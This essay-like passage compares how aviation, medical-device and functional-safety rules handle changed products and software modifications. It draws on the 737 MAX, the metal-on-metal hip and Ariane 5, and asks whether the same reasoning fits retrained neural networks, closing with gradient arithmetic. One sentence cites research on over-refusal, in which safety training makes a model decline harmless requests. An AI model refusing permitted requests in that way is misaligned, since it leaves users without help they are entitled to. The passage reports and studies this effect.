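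Engineers could have traced the effects of the change through the MAX, despite its complexity, because they had designed the connection between the sensor and MCAS and could follow it in the design records. The people responsible for the process did not look in the right place or connect the information they had. A retrained network has no such records for tracing the effects of a change.

### Attempts to reform the rule

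In the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020, Congress directed the FAA to re-examine how it certifies changed products. The agency worked with other countries' regulators in an International Authorities Working Group, and in April 2024 it set up an advisory committee consisting mainly of manufacturers and other industry specialists. That December, the Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee (2024) delivered 14 recommendations, five of them about affected areas.

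The committee wanted the FAA to define the term properly and to tell applicants how to check that their list of affected areas was complete. It also proposed that applicants keep revising the list as a project develops. A list drawn up only at the start could not have accounted for the later changes to MCAS.

The FAA responded in July 2025 by asking for more detail. The committee's *Changed Product Rule (CPR) Aviation Rulemaking Committee (ARC) Addendum to Final Report* (July 2026) made 28 further recommendations. It again called for a revised definition of "affected area" and a standard, repeated procedure for finding these areas and confirming that none is missing.

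Another recommendation is that applicants enlarge the affected area for requirements with a "broad scope of applicability", which cannot be checked on the altered part alone. The regulation on flight-crew equipment seems to be a good example, since it covers each item both individually and in combination with others. A new warning light might be clear by itself but confusing when five others come on at the same time.

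The international working group objected to several of the committee's definitions in August and October 2025. It argued that the original definition of a product-level change was complex and imprecise, and might lead regulators to classify fewer changes as significant. The committee simplified that definition. The group also disagreed with the committee's definition of the assumptions used for certification, particularly because it left the reuse and extrapolation of existing data out of the decision on significance. The committee thought the group had confused extending a method with extending data, but agreed to drop the word "extrapolated".

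Another disagreement was over how much old evidence has to fail before an aircraft needs a new certificate. The threshold in the 2016 circular is most of the existing proof. The committee's proposed wording would require a new certificate only when nearly all the compliance data must be re-established and little or none of it can be reused. On a plain reading, that is a higher threshold, so fewer changes would count as substantial. The regulators, however, held that a finding that needs re-evaluation counts towards the threshold even if the applicant ends up reusing it.

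None of this had changed the rules by July 2026. The Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee was still quoting the existing text of section 21.19 and proposing amendments to the 2016 circular. The FAA is free to reject the committee's recommendations.

### Which class would a weight update fall into?

Applying the FAA's classes to a weight update is an analogy, because the classes were not written for language models and aviation regulators are developing separate guidance on machine learning. Suppose a developer fully fine-tunes a chatbot that has passed a safety evaluation, without changing its arrangement of layers or its intended use.

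The criteria for a significant change might well miss fine-tuning, because the network keeps its general configuration and the developer uses the same kind of training. It is harder to judge whether the assumptions behind the approval still hold. If the approval relied on a measured rate of refusing dangerous requests, fine-tuning makes that measurement out of date. But the rate may still be accurate, and the criterion applies only when an assumption is no longer valid. The reviewers of the 737 MAX noticed a similar gap in the circular, whose guidance on substantial changes focuses on large structural changes and does not count changes in software.

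The test for a substantial change gives a different answer, because it concerns the proof. Nearly all the chatbot's safety evidence comes from running the old weights, so most of the existing proof would no longer apply. The test questions and scoring methods could be reused, and the circular's test does mention methods, but those methods have to support a similarity argument. An engineer with a validated model of a wing can calculate how a heavier aircraft will behave from what is known about the lighter one. The chatbot's developer has no such model for predicting how a change in the weights will change the answers, and can only run the tests again. The change therefore seems better classed as substantial.

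The answer would be different for an aircraft in which a small network did one job, such as recognising runway markings, because most of the evidence about the aircraft would still apply after the network was retrained.

The committee's 2026 proposals would complicate the chatbot's case. Under the current circular, the applicant checks whether a change is substantial before considering whether it is significant. The committee would instead define a substantial change as a kind of significant change. If a weight update kept the same configuration, construction and assumptions, the applicant might then never apply the test for substantial change, which the update would fail.

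Cumulative change would be the hardest part of the rule to apply to AI models. The FAA can combine increases of 3, 4 and 5 per cent because all three are increases in weight. Successive rounds of fine-tuning have no common unit, and the total change is hard to infer from small differences between neighbouring versions. If each of three updates changes the answers to 1 per cent of the test questions, the latest version could differ from the original on between 0 and 3 per cent of the questions. The developer would have to compare the latest version directly with the last one that went through the full evaluation.

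## Does substantial equivalence for medical devices depend on locality?

US rules for medical devices call for a direct comparison of this kind when a manufacturer decides whether a change needs the FDA's review. This decision depends largely on locality, because the manufacturer has to judge what the change could affect. If the change does need review, the FDA decides whether the device is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a device already lawfully on sale. That depends on how similar the two devices are as a whole, and reviewers can usually decide it without locating a change.

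### Comparing two whole devices

Section 513(i) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines substantial equivalence. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. It must also have either the same technological characteristics or different ones that raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness. If the characteristics differ, the manufacturer must also show that the device is as safe and effective as one lawfully on sale. The FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014) turns this definition into decisions that reviewers take in order:

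1. Is the predicate lawfully on sale?
2. Do the two devices have the same intended use?
3. Do they have the same technological characteristics?
4. If not, do the differences raise different questions of safety or effectiveness?
5. If they don't, are the methods for testing the differences acceptable, and do the results show equivalence?

A different question is one that did not apply to the predicate but poses a significant concern for the new device. In one of the FDA's examples, the predicate dissects embryos mechanically and the new device uses electrical energy, for example in a laser. Heat might harm the embryo, a risk reviewers never had to consider for the mechanical tool. The new device therefore fails at the fourth decision, although it does the same job. Its manufacturer would need another route, such as premarket approval, which requires independent proof that the device is safe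 and effective.

Substantial equivalence decisions do not require a change to have a known place or boundary. The predicate may be another company's product with entirely different parts, in which case there is no change to locate. The FDA says it generally relies in part on its earlier finding about the predicate's safety, and that it needs more evidence as the important differences increase. The reasoning is that the predicate is acceptable and the new device resembles it in the ways that matter, so the new device is acceptable too. Some forms of derivative certification therefore do not assume locality.

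The FDA cleared a new version of Accipiolx, a product that flags possible bleeding in brain scans, as substantially equivalent even though its maker had replaced the detection algorithm. The new algorithm was a convolutional neural network, a common type of network for images. Yuba and Iwasaki (2023), in *Performance evaluation methods for improvements at post-market*, searched 69 AI devices that analyse medical images and found eight products, including Accipiolx, that manufacturers had modified and resubmitted. In a test on 360 images, the new version detected 97 per cent of bleeds and correctly identified 93 per cent of the images without one. The old version had scored 92 and 86 per cent in a separate test.

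Locality does matter when a manufacturer combines features from several predicates. The FDA accepts, for example, that a monitor measuring several vital signs can be equivalent to a set of devices that each measure one, if no measurement interferes with the others. Without that condition, evidence about each function would not support a claim about the combination. The agency limits this practice by generally requiring that reviewers can make the first four decisions using a single predicate.

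### Deciding whether a change needs review

Under 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3), a manufacturer that modifies its own cleared device must submit a new 510(k) if the change "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" or is a major change in intended use. The manufacturer makes the initial decision. If it decides that the change does not require a new 510(k), it records its reasons and keeps selling the device under the existing clearance.

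The FDA's 2011 draft guidance on where to set that threshold caused such an uproar that Congress ordered the agency to withdraw it and start again, according to the National Law Review. The FDA's replacement guidance for software, *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), was still in force in 2026.

Under this guidance, a manufacturer usually needs no new submission for a change that only strengthens cybersecurity or only restores the device to its cleared specification. Any other change probably needs a new 510(k) if it creates or alters a risk of serious harm that the cleared device does not already control, requires a new or altered safeguard to prevent such harm, or could significantly affect clinical performance.

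These judgements depend on tracing a change's effects. The FDA warns manufacturers about unintended consequences, such as an operating-system upgrade that disturbs other code in the device. It says such effects may be much less likely in a planned, modular design than in code without clear boundaries between its functions. Parnas made a similar case for dividing a program into modules.

The guidance also distinguishes where a change is made from what it affects. Putting a new company logo on every screen might require changes to many modules, but it probably needs no submission because it is unlikely to affect safety. Completely rewriting a core algorithm may require a submission even if the manufacturer's performance claims stay the same, because the rewrite might affect performance indirectly.

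If a manufacturer judges that a change could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, it must submit a new 510(k) even when the device passes every routine test. Tests can only confirm or cast doubt on an earlier judgement that no submission is needed. This rule is hard on developers of retrained networks, who rarely have grounds other than testing for ruling out an effect on diagnosis. In one of the FDA's examples, a change to an algorithm that detects dangerous heart rhythms needs a new 510(k) because it alters how well the device detects them. The FDA's *Medical Devices; Technical Amendments* (2024) exempts changes that follow a plan the agency has already cleared.

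To keep small changes from accumulating, the manufacturer must compare each new version with the device described in its most recently cleared 510(k), counting every change made since then. The FDA notes that this comparison differs from the one for substantial equivalence. But each newly cleared version becomes the starting point for later comparisons, and its predicate may be the version immediately before it.

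### How small differences add up

Locality and similarity have different consequences over a long series of changes. If ten successive changes leave a car's brakes unaffected, the original evidence about the brakes is still valid after the tenth. If ten successive devices each closely resemble the one before, the tenth may be quite unlike the first. Suppose a device may score up to δ percentage points below its predicate and still count as equivalent. After n generations, the score could have fallen by

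n × δ

With an allowance of 1 point, ten generations could lose 10 points.

The FDA does not apply a single allowance like this, but small tests can have the same effect. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) examined 691 AI devices, 668 of which went through the 510(k) route. Among the 323 that reported a sample size, the median was 300. If half of 300 patients have a disease and the device detects 93 per cent of those cases, the margin of error for that detection rate is about 4 percentage points either way. A real drop of 2 points could easily go unnoticed in each generation.

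Yuba and Iwasaki's survey includes one such step that is hard to interpret. When the manufacturer of HALO, a stroke-detection product, added support for Philips scanners, the share of unaffected patients whom the software correctly identified went from 87 to 85.9 per cent. The two tests used different numbers of images, so the difference may be due to chance. The survey describes the performance as comparable, which is reasonable for one step but would be less reassuring after several more like it.

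Two devices can also resemble the same predicate but still differ from each other. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules* (2026), a review of AI tools that assess deposits in the heart's arteries, points out that clearance does not establish that current devices give comparable results.

### The metal-on-metal hip

The best-known long chain of predicates belongs to DePuy's ASR, an artificial hip in which a metal ball moves inside a metal cup. In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013) traced its predicates, and their predicates in turn, and found 95 different devices. They objected that equivalence reviews often rely on predicates that nobody had assessed for safety and effectiveness, including some that doctors no longer used.

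In a passage quoted by the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS), they concluded that the ASR "was never shown to be safe and effective". They thought a clinical trial might have revealed the problem that appeared in Australia's joint registry. After nine months, patients with the ASR needed repeat surgery more often than patients with conventional hips, and the difference then grew sharply. In May 2011, the FDA ordered manufacturers of metal-on-metal hips to study their products in use, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* (2012).

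The ASR's chain of predicates did not lead back to good evidence, and this was a more basic problem than its length. A long chain could be sound if someone had established the safety of the first device and tested each later one thoroughly. But any device on sale before 28 May 1976 can be a predicate if it does not require premarket approval, so a chain may end at a product that never had a safety review. Even a device that its manufacturer has voluntarily recalled can be a predicate, as Infection Control Today reported, unless the FDA removed it from the market or a court found that the company had misbranded it.

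The paper also notes that manufacturers could claim equivalence to parts of earlier devices. Such a claim again assumes that the parts don't interfere with each other. A ball and a cup that each resemble a successful part may still wear badly against each other, so evidence about the separate parts doesn't show that the joint is safe.

### Predicates of AI devices

Studies of AI devices have found that generations are short and that some devices descend from predicates without AI. Muehlematter and colleagues (2023), in *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices*, mapped the predicate networks of AI devices that the FDA cleared between 2019 and 2021, and found that more than a third originated from devices without AI in the first generation.

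Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, examined all 168 machine learning-enabled devices that the FDA authorised in 2024. Of these, 159 came through the 510(k) route, and 155 had an identifiable main predicate. These 155 relied on 141 different predicates, 50 of which did not use AI. When an AI device has a predicate without AI, there are no earlier weights to compare, so the claim of equivalence can only be about what the devices are for and how well they perform.

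The median predicate had been on the market for 2.2 years. At that rate, a chain of predicates would reach ten generations in about 22 years. The study went back only one generation, so it cannot show whether performance has drifted. Outsiders would struggle to check this, because only 49 of the 168 public summaries reported both the share of cases a device detected and the share of unaffected patients it correctly ruled out.

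### Criticism and defence of the route

In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, an independent US advisory body, reviewed the 35-year-old 510(k) route. *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) explains that Congress meant the route as a stopgap while the FDA classified devices already on sale. The institute's committee found that assessing equivalence generally does not require evidence of safety or effectiveness. According to Medical Xpress' *FDA should invest in developing a new medical device clearance process* (2011), it concluded that the route had no legal basis for reliably screening moderate-risk devices and that reform could not supply one. The committee wanted a new system with better monitoring after sale.

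This criticism of the legal standard doesn't establish that the devices cleared under it are unsafe. In *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process*, the FDA defends the route as a balance between rapid patient access to devices and reasonable assurance of safety. Almarie and colleagues found a median review time of 151 days for AI devices using the 510(k) route, compared with 372 for those using De Novo, a route for devices without a suitable predicate.

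Defenders can also point out that critics selected the ASR because it failed. Without knowing how many equally long chains produced safe devices, nobody can calculate how often the method fails. Abolishing the route would not guarantee better evidence either. Redberg, who co-wrote the hip article, told the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF, 2013) that even premarket approval does not always involve a randomised trial.

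The defence is most convincing when the predicate has strong evidence of its own and the manufacturer compares the two devices directly. It is much weaker when the FDA had found only that the predicate was equivalent to an older device.

### A classifier retrained for a new scanner

Suppose a company sells software that flags possible brain bleeds on images from scanner A. Hospitals want to use it with scanner B, so the company fine-tunes the network on images from B and plans to sell one updated version for both scanners. The answers below are a likely reading of the FDA's guidance.

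| Question | Likely answer | Does the answer need tests on images from scanner A? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity or restore the cleared specification? | No, it adds a scanner | No |
| Could it create or alter an uncontrolled risk of serious harm? | Yes, the new weights might miss bleeds on either scanner | No, the possibility is enough |
| Could it significantly affect clinical performance? | Yes | No, for the same reason |
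| Does the new version have the same intended use as the old one? | Yes, if the patients and the clinical purpose are the same | No |
| Does it have the same technological characteristics? | Arguably not | No |
| Do the differences raise different questions of safety or effectiveness? | Probably not, since missed bleeds and false alarms were already the main concerns | No |
| Is it as safe and effective as the old version? | Unknown until the company tests it | Yes, along with tests on images from scanner B |

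The company therefore needs a new 510(k), and it can determine this without running any tests. The regulations also require it to submit data showing that it has considered how the change affects safety and effectiveness.

The company might propose testing only images from scanner B, because only B is new. This argument from locality fails because images from scanner A now pass through altered weights. It would be stronger if the company had left the cleared network unchanged and trained a separate one for B. The old tests on A might then remain valid, provided that the software always sent each image to the right network.

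With a single retrained network, the company should run the old and new versions on the same images from A, for which it already has the experts' diagnoses.

Real manufacturers have added support for scanners in much this way. In the survey by Yuba and Iwasaki, five of the eight products gained support for another company's imaging equipment, and each time the manufacturer tested the software on its own, without radiologists. When two breast-cancer products added support for three-dimensional mammography, a different kind of imaging, their manufacturers ran new studies of how well radiologists performed with the software.

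One of the five, GI Genius, helps doctors find growths in the colon. Its original evidence included a randomised trial with 700 patients. Doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 54.8 per cent of patients when they used the software and 40.4 per cent when they did not. When the manufacturer added support for Fujifilm endoscopes, it compared the old and new versions on the same 40 videos. The new version detected 86.5 per cent of growths, measured frame by frame, and the old one 82 per cent. The manufacturer did not repeat the trial. Citing the trial's result for the new version assumes that software that does at least as well on the videos will help doctors at least as much with patients.

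## How do functional-safety standards contain a software change?

Functional-safety standards deal with software changes more directly than the aviation and medical-device rules do, because they list the work engineers must repeat after changing a program. The general standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. ISO 26262 adapts it for road vehicles, and a separate document, DO-178C, covers aircraft software.

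IEC 61508 grades each safety function by how reliably it must work, from safety integrity level (SIL) 1 to SIL 4. For a function that operates continuously, SIL 1 allows up to one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours and SIL 4 up to one in 100 million. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the standard's third edition, sets the lowest failure rate anyone may claim for a single system at one dangerous failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

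Nobody can run a program for long enough to measure such a rate. Software also fails because of mistakes in its design, and according to the draft, the probability of such failures generally cannot be quantified. The standard therefore requires stricter methods for building and checking software at higher levels, and the records of that work become part of the safety evidence.

### The procedure for changing software

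A note in a draft of the first edition, IEC (1997), says that software cannot be maintained and "is always modified". Unlike replacing a worn seal in a pump, which restores the pump to its earlier state, fixing a software fault creates a different program.

Under clause 7.8 of that draft, a modification starts with an authorised request that names the proposed change, the reasons for it and the hazards it may affect. Engineers then analyse the change's impact to decide whether they need a new hazard analysis and which phases of development to repeat. If the change affects functional safety, they return to an appropriate phase and repeat every later one.

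Impact analysis amounts to tracing a change through a dependency graph. Myklebust, Stålhane and colleagues write in *Change Impact Analysis as required by safety standards, what to do?* that the standard gives no guidance on how to do this. They consider the analysis extremely difficult and costly without traceability (records linking each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it). Inadequate impact analysis reports have delayed products by months or even years.

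*Practitioners' Perspectives on Change Impact Analysis for Safety-Critical Software* (2016) describes how one maker of industrial control systems analyzes the impact of software changes. The company's program has evolved since the 1980s and contains over a million lines of code. Before changing the code, engineers record on a form which files they will modify, the files' integrity levels, and how the change affects the system's general functions. The completed forms are a crucial part of the company's safety case.

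The 1997 draft also grades the techniques for checking a change:

| Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyse the impact | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Verify the changed module again | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Verify the affected modules again | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
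| Validate the complete system again | No recommendation | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |

Engineers who omit a highly recommended technique should give their reasons in the safety plan and agree them with the assessor.

The last two rows show how far the draft lets engineers rely on the boundaries between modules. At SIL 1, they can rely heavily on the impact analysis and may even be able to justify not reverifying an affected module. At SIL 3 and SIL 4, they should also test the complete system, which might expose an effect the analysis missed. Even then, locality saves work, because they can keep the verification results for each module the change does not affect.

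The second edition, published in 2010, relaxes this by listing regression validation as an alternative to validating the complete system. Engineers who choose it rerun a selection of tests, and if they use the impact analysis to select them, the tests may also miss an effect that the analysis missed. The 61508 Association's *CASS GUIDE 508 SW IEC61508 3 Software TOES v3.3* (2023) is more demanding. It tells assessors to look for a process that includes both regression testing and revalidation of the complete system, at every integrity level.

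The third edition will probably not change this much. The 2025 draft restores the modification requirements to their status in the second edition, with some clarification. IEC (2026) lists new requirements on regression testing. Voting on the text is due to close on 13 November 2026.

### Cars and aircraft

ISO 26262 has its own four levels, A to D, and a similar procedure. For each change request, engineers identify which documents and components it affects and how it could affect safety, and an authorised person then decides whether to accept it. Myklebust and colleagues note that the standard distinguishes between changing a product during its life cycle and modifying an existing product to create a new one.

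The 2018 edition also requires an impact analysis when a manufacturer reuses an unaltered system in a different environment. For example, if a carmaker puts an existing brake controller into a heavier car, its engineers must check whether the old safety work applies to the new car.

DO-178C, published in 2011, covers changes to existing software under "previously developed software". Engineers who modify a program must analyse how the change affects its requirements and architecture. The standard warns that coupling between components may force them to verify more than the part they modified. It suggests finding the affected area by tracing how data and control pass through the program, how its timing changes, and which requirements lead to which code.

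DO-178C also covers software that is moved to another aircraft or processor, or rebuilt with another compiler, the tool that translates source code into instructions for the processor. If a new compiler or new settings produce different instructions, results from tests of the old instructions may not be valid, and engineers should not use them for the new application. Compilers can also optimise code, which means rearranging it to make it more efficient, and this may remove a safety check that appears to do nothing. The 61508 Association therefore says assessors should treat any change of optimisation level as a significant modification.

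Recompiling a program is probably the closest parallel in conventional software to retraining a network. The machine instructions may differ throughout even when the source code is identical. But engineers who recompile a program still have its specification and its design, including the division into modules.

### Building a boundary and showing that it holds

These standards require engineers to show that two parts of a program are independent before treating them that way. Under IEC 61508, if one program performs safety functions at different safety integrity levels (SILs), engineers must treat all of it as belonging to the highest level unless they show that the functions are adequately independent or that they can control any breach of independence. Manufacturers therefore have a financial reason to build boundaries between modules, since developing an entire program to SIL 3 costs more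 than developing one module to that level.

ISO 26262 calls the required property freedom from interference. It means that no failure in one element can spread to another and cause it to violate a safety requirement. For software, the standard groups the possible routes under memory, timing and communication. The imaginary drug pump shows how each could matter if the logger and the controller share a processor:

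| Route | What could go wrong in the pump | A way to prevent or detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | The logger overwrites the dose setting | Hardware blocks writes outside the memory assigned to the logger |
| Processor time | The logger runs too long and delays the controller | The operating system stops the logger when its time slot ends |
| Communication | A command to the motor arrives late, twice or corrupted | Messages carry a counter and a checksum, and the motor stops safely if none arrives in time |

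Engineers call this separation partitioning. Suppose the operating system runs the pump's software in 10-millisecond cycles and reserves 6 milliseconds for the controller and 2 for the logger. A new logger that needs 5 milliseconds to write a record will fall behind, but it can't take time from the controller. If the memory and communication protections also hold, the engineers can remove the dependency graph's arrow from the logger to the controller. After a change to the logger, they can then keep nine of the twelve pieces of evidence instead of six.

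Partitioning depends on the operating system and the protection hardware, so a change to either could affect every partition. DO-178C therefore requires engineers to develop the partitioning software to at least the level of the most critical component it protects. The draft third edition of IEC 61508 has an annex on keeping software elements on one computer from interfering with each other, with separate parts on independence in space and in time.

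In *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures* (1999), John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, wrote that engineers have to prove a shared computer contains faults as well as an idealised system would. In that system, every partition has its own processor and devices, and partitions communicate only over dedicated lines.

For memory, this means that software in one partition can't change another's code or private data, or command its devices. For time, it means that software in one partition can't affect how promptly or regularly another gets access to a shared resource. The time condition is harder to meet, because reserving the right number of milliseconds isn't enough. If the pump's logger fills the processor's cache, a small store of recently used data, the controller may run more slowly in its own time slot.

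Even with perfect partitioning, as in Rushby's idealised system, a faulty computer could still send a wrong value over a legitimate connection. If the filter reported a blocked tube as clear, the pump's partitions would not protect the patient. Engineers therefore also need evidence about what each component sends and how the receiving component responds.

### Why component guarantees do not add up

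Authorities certify an aircraft as a whole. Rushby's *Modular Certification* (2002) examines how a manufacturer could have a software component largely approved in advance and then use it in several aircraft. It uses assume-guarantee reasoning, in which engineers prove that a component has some property provided that its surroundings meet stated assumptions. They must then show that the other components satisfy those assumptions.

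These proofs can become circular. Suppose engineers prove that component A outputs 0 whenever B outputs 0, and that B outputs 0 whenever A does. It is tempting to conclude that both always output 0, but both could output 1 forever without contradicting either proof. Rushby adopted a rule by the computer scientist Kenneth McMillan that avoids the circle by ordering the claims in time:

if B output 0 at every step before t, then A outputs 0 at step t

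if A output 0 at every step before t, then B outputs 0 at step t

No steps come before step 0, so the conditions hold automatically and both components output 0. They must therefore also output 0 at step 1, and at every later step.

If B fails, an assumption behind A's guarantee may also become false, so the guarantee no longer applies when people most need to know how A will behave. Rushby therefore separated normal assumptions and guarantees from abnormal ones, which cover failures. For example, a pump controller might guarantee to deliver the correct dose if the filter works, and to stop the motor if the filter's readings cease.

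He concluded that engineers must verify that each component functions safely, that its guarantees hold under its assumptions, and that its failures stay controlled so that one does not set off others. Partitioning is needed to rule out interactions that the guarantees don't cover.

A proof about an unchanged component remains mathematically valid, but engineers can use it in a new system only if that system satisfies the proof's assumptions. The same applies to tests. Rockwell Automation warns in its safety-controller manual, *Validate the Project*, that a validation test is valid only for the specific application tested. Anyone who moves the application to another installation must validate it again with the new sensors, wiring and equipment.

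### Ariane 5 flight 501

The European rocket Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996. About 40 seconds after the flight sequence began, it veered off course, broke up and exploded. An inquiry board chaired by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions published its findings the following month in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996).

The failure began in the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's motion and sends the results to the main computer. Ariane 5 carried two identical units, one as a backup, and their software was almost the same as on Ariane 4. One routine converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can be no larger than 32,767. The number had always fitted on Ariane 4's trajectory, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the number became too large.

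The program had no handler for an error in that conversion, so the unit shut down. The main computer could not switch to the backup, which had failed in the same way 72 milliseconds earlier. The main computer then treated diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits. The rocket turned so sharply against the airflow that the boosters began to tear away, which triggered its self-destruct system.

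The routine had no purpose at that point in the flight. It aligned the system before launch. On earlier versions of Ariane, engineers had let it keep running after lift-off so that a crew could quickly restart an interrupted countdown, but Ariane 5 did not need this feature.

The engineers had identified seven variables that could cause such an error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected partly to limit the load on the processor, and because they believed that physical limits or a large safety margin would keep the values in range. The project partners had also agreed not to include Ariane 5's trajectory in the unit's specification, so nobody could use the specification to check that belief.

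Testing the unit on the new trajectory might still have exposed the problem, but nobody did this. In simulations of the complete rocket, engineers replaced the unit with a software model, partly because they considered the real one already qualified. The board found that including the real unit, or simulating its behaviour in more detail, could have revealed the fault.

The Ariane 4 evidence was sound for Ariane 4, but it depended on the trajectory as well as the code. Engineers applied it to Ariane 5 as if it depended only on the code. The angle sensor on the 737 MAX raised a similar problem because it was an unchanged part in a changed aircraft.

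Partitioning would not have saved the rocket. Each unit already had its own processor, and the wrong data reached the main computer over the proper connection. The backup could not help because it ran the same software under the same false assumption. An impact analysis that started from the new trajectory could have led engineers to the routine, because they had recorded which variables were at risk and could have calculated how large each would become.

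### Where a neural network falls short

For conventional software, the 61508 Association tells assessors to look for a specification of every module and for code divided the same way as the design. Modules should depend on each other as little as possible. Tests should show that each module performs its intended function and no unintended ones. At SIL 3 and SIL 4, engineers must be able to trace these tests to the design.

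A neural network as a whole can meet some of these conditions, because a developer can specify its inputs and its required accuracy. Its individual layers are separate in the code, but developers have no specification for what layer 12 should output when a pedestrian steps into the road, so they cannot write a test for that layer alone. They can trace a requirement to detect pedestrians to training images and test results, but generally not to particular weights. Myklebust and colleagues begin an impact analysis by using traceability to find what needs to change, and for a network this step usually identifies all the weights.

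The network also has no enforced partitions between its functions, such as recognising cyclists and recognising pedestrians. Retraining barely alters a typical network's running time, because the network performs the same calculations whatever values its weights have. This avoids one kind of interference, but it doesn't show that the network's answers are correct.

The standards' measures of test coverage are not much help either. The 61508 Association expects tests to execute every statement in a module from SIL 2 upwards and every branch from SIL 3. But a single picture may execute nearly every statement in the code that runs a simple image classifier, because each picture goes through the same multiplications. A developer could reach full coverage and still know almost nothing about how the network handles other pictures.

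IEC 61508's requirements for data include checking that the values are correct. These requirements would still apply if a developer argued that a retrained model's weights are data and that the program has not changed. An engineer can check a pump's maximum dose against a medical specification, but there is no such specification for a single weight of 0.395. The only available check is to run the network.

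The standards do not prevent a developer from retraining a network and retesting it as one changed module. Under the 1997 table, the developer would also verify any other modules the change affects and, at the higher levels, validate the complete system. Retesting may still not be enough. According to a document hosted by the UK's nuclear regulator, ONR, it is widely accepted that a software safety assessment cannot be limited to verifying and testing the finished code, because the quality of the specification and design also matters. IEC's 2025 draft leaves the use of AI to separate guidance.

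## Why does training on one task alter a network's outputs on others?

A neural network has no partitions between its functions, so training it on one task can change how it performs others. The arithmetic of the training step shows how this effect spreads and when it is zero.

### The effect of one training step

Suppose a developer trains a network with a single output f on one input x. The error e is the output minus the desired value. If the loss is half the squared error, the step changes the weights by

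Δw = −η · e · g(x)

where η is the learning rate and g(x) lists the gradient of the output, ∂f/∂w, for every weight. At another input z, small changes in the weights alter the output by about g(z)·Δw. Substituting the first expression gives

Δf(z) ≈ −η · e · g(x)·g(z)

The inner product g(x)·g(z) multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds the results. If the error is nonzero, this estimate is zero only when the inner product is zero, which means the gradients are orthogonal.

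In the linear model f(x) = w·x, the gradient at any input is the input itself, and the formula is exact. Suppose the weights are (0.5, −0.5) and the developer trains on the input (1, 0), where the output is 0.5 but should be 1.5. The error is −1, so one step with a learning rate of 0.1 raises the first weight to 0.6 and leaves the second unchanged.

| Input | Inner product with (1, 0) | Change in linear output | Change with a rectified unit |
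|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | +0.06 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (−1, 0) | −1 | −0.1 | 0 |

The last column is for a rectified unit, which outputs zero whenever w·x is negative. At (0.6, 0.8), w·x is −0.1 before the step and −0.04 after it, so the output stays at exactly zero. A second step of the same size would raise w·x to 0.02, and the output would change. Some modular designs switch off whole blocks of weights for certain inputs, so that training those blocks doesn't change the outputs for those inputs.

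Gradients can also be orthogonal because their terms cancel, which is less reliable. The gradients (1, 2) and (2, −1) have an inner product of zero, although the outputs at both inputs depend on both weights. Adam, a common training method for language models, rescales the gradients and often moves all weights by similar amounts. If it raises both weights by 0.1, the output at the second input changes by 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1.

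The doctoral thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) derives a similar formula with three factors for networks that output probabilities. The first factor is the gap between the network's prediction and the target on the training example, and the second is the gradient overlap. The third keeps the probabilities at the other input adding up to 1, so if one answer becomes more likely there, others must become less likely.

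*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies the formula to over-refusal, in which a model declines harmless requests. If a harmless request and a dangerous one have overlapping gradients, training the model to refuse the dangerous one can also make it more likely to refuse the harmless one. The paper analyses only the first fragment of each answer, because every later fragment also depends on the ones before it.

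### From one step to a whole update

The formula's error grows roughly with the square of the step size. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* argues that the terms the formula leaves out are unimportant over a few small steps but may matter over a long training run, because the gradients change along with the weights.

In experiments on 14 language tasks, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) found in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* that fine-tuning often stayed close to the simple picture when they phrased the task as filling in a missing word. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that the overlaps in a language model change in size during fine-tuning, but their overall pattern remains stable. Overlaps measured before an update may therefore indicate which outputs it will affect.

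A developer could use gradients for change impact analysis by keeping the old result of every test whose gradient is orthogonal to those of the new training examples. This would resemble Rothermel and Harrold's method of selecting tests, but without its guarantee, because the formula is approximate. It would also save no work, because calculating a test's gradient takes more computation than running the test on the new network.

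Exact zeros are also likely to be rare in a language model. As in the linear model, the gradient overlap between two inputs for the last layer's weights is the inner product of their features, which are the numbers that enter that layer. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, measured how closely the features of different samples pointed in the same direction, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means orthogonal. The average was 0.61 in one model and 0.66 in another, and the lowest values were 0.25 and 0.04.

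When all these overlaps are positive, this part of the update pushes up the rewarded fragment in every context, even where it is inappropriate. Changes to the weights in earlier layers can strengthen or offset this push.

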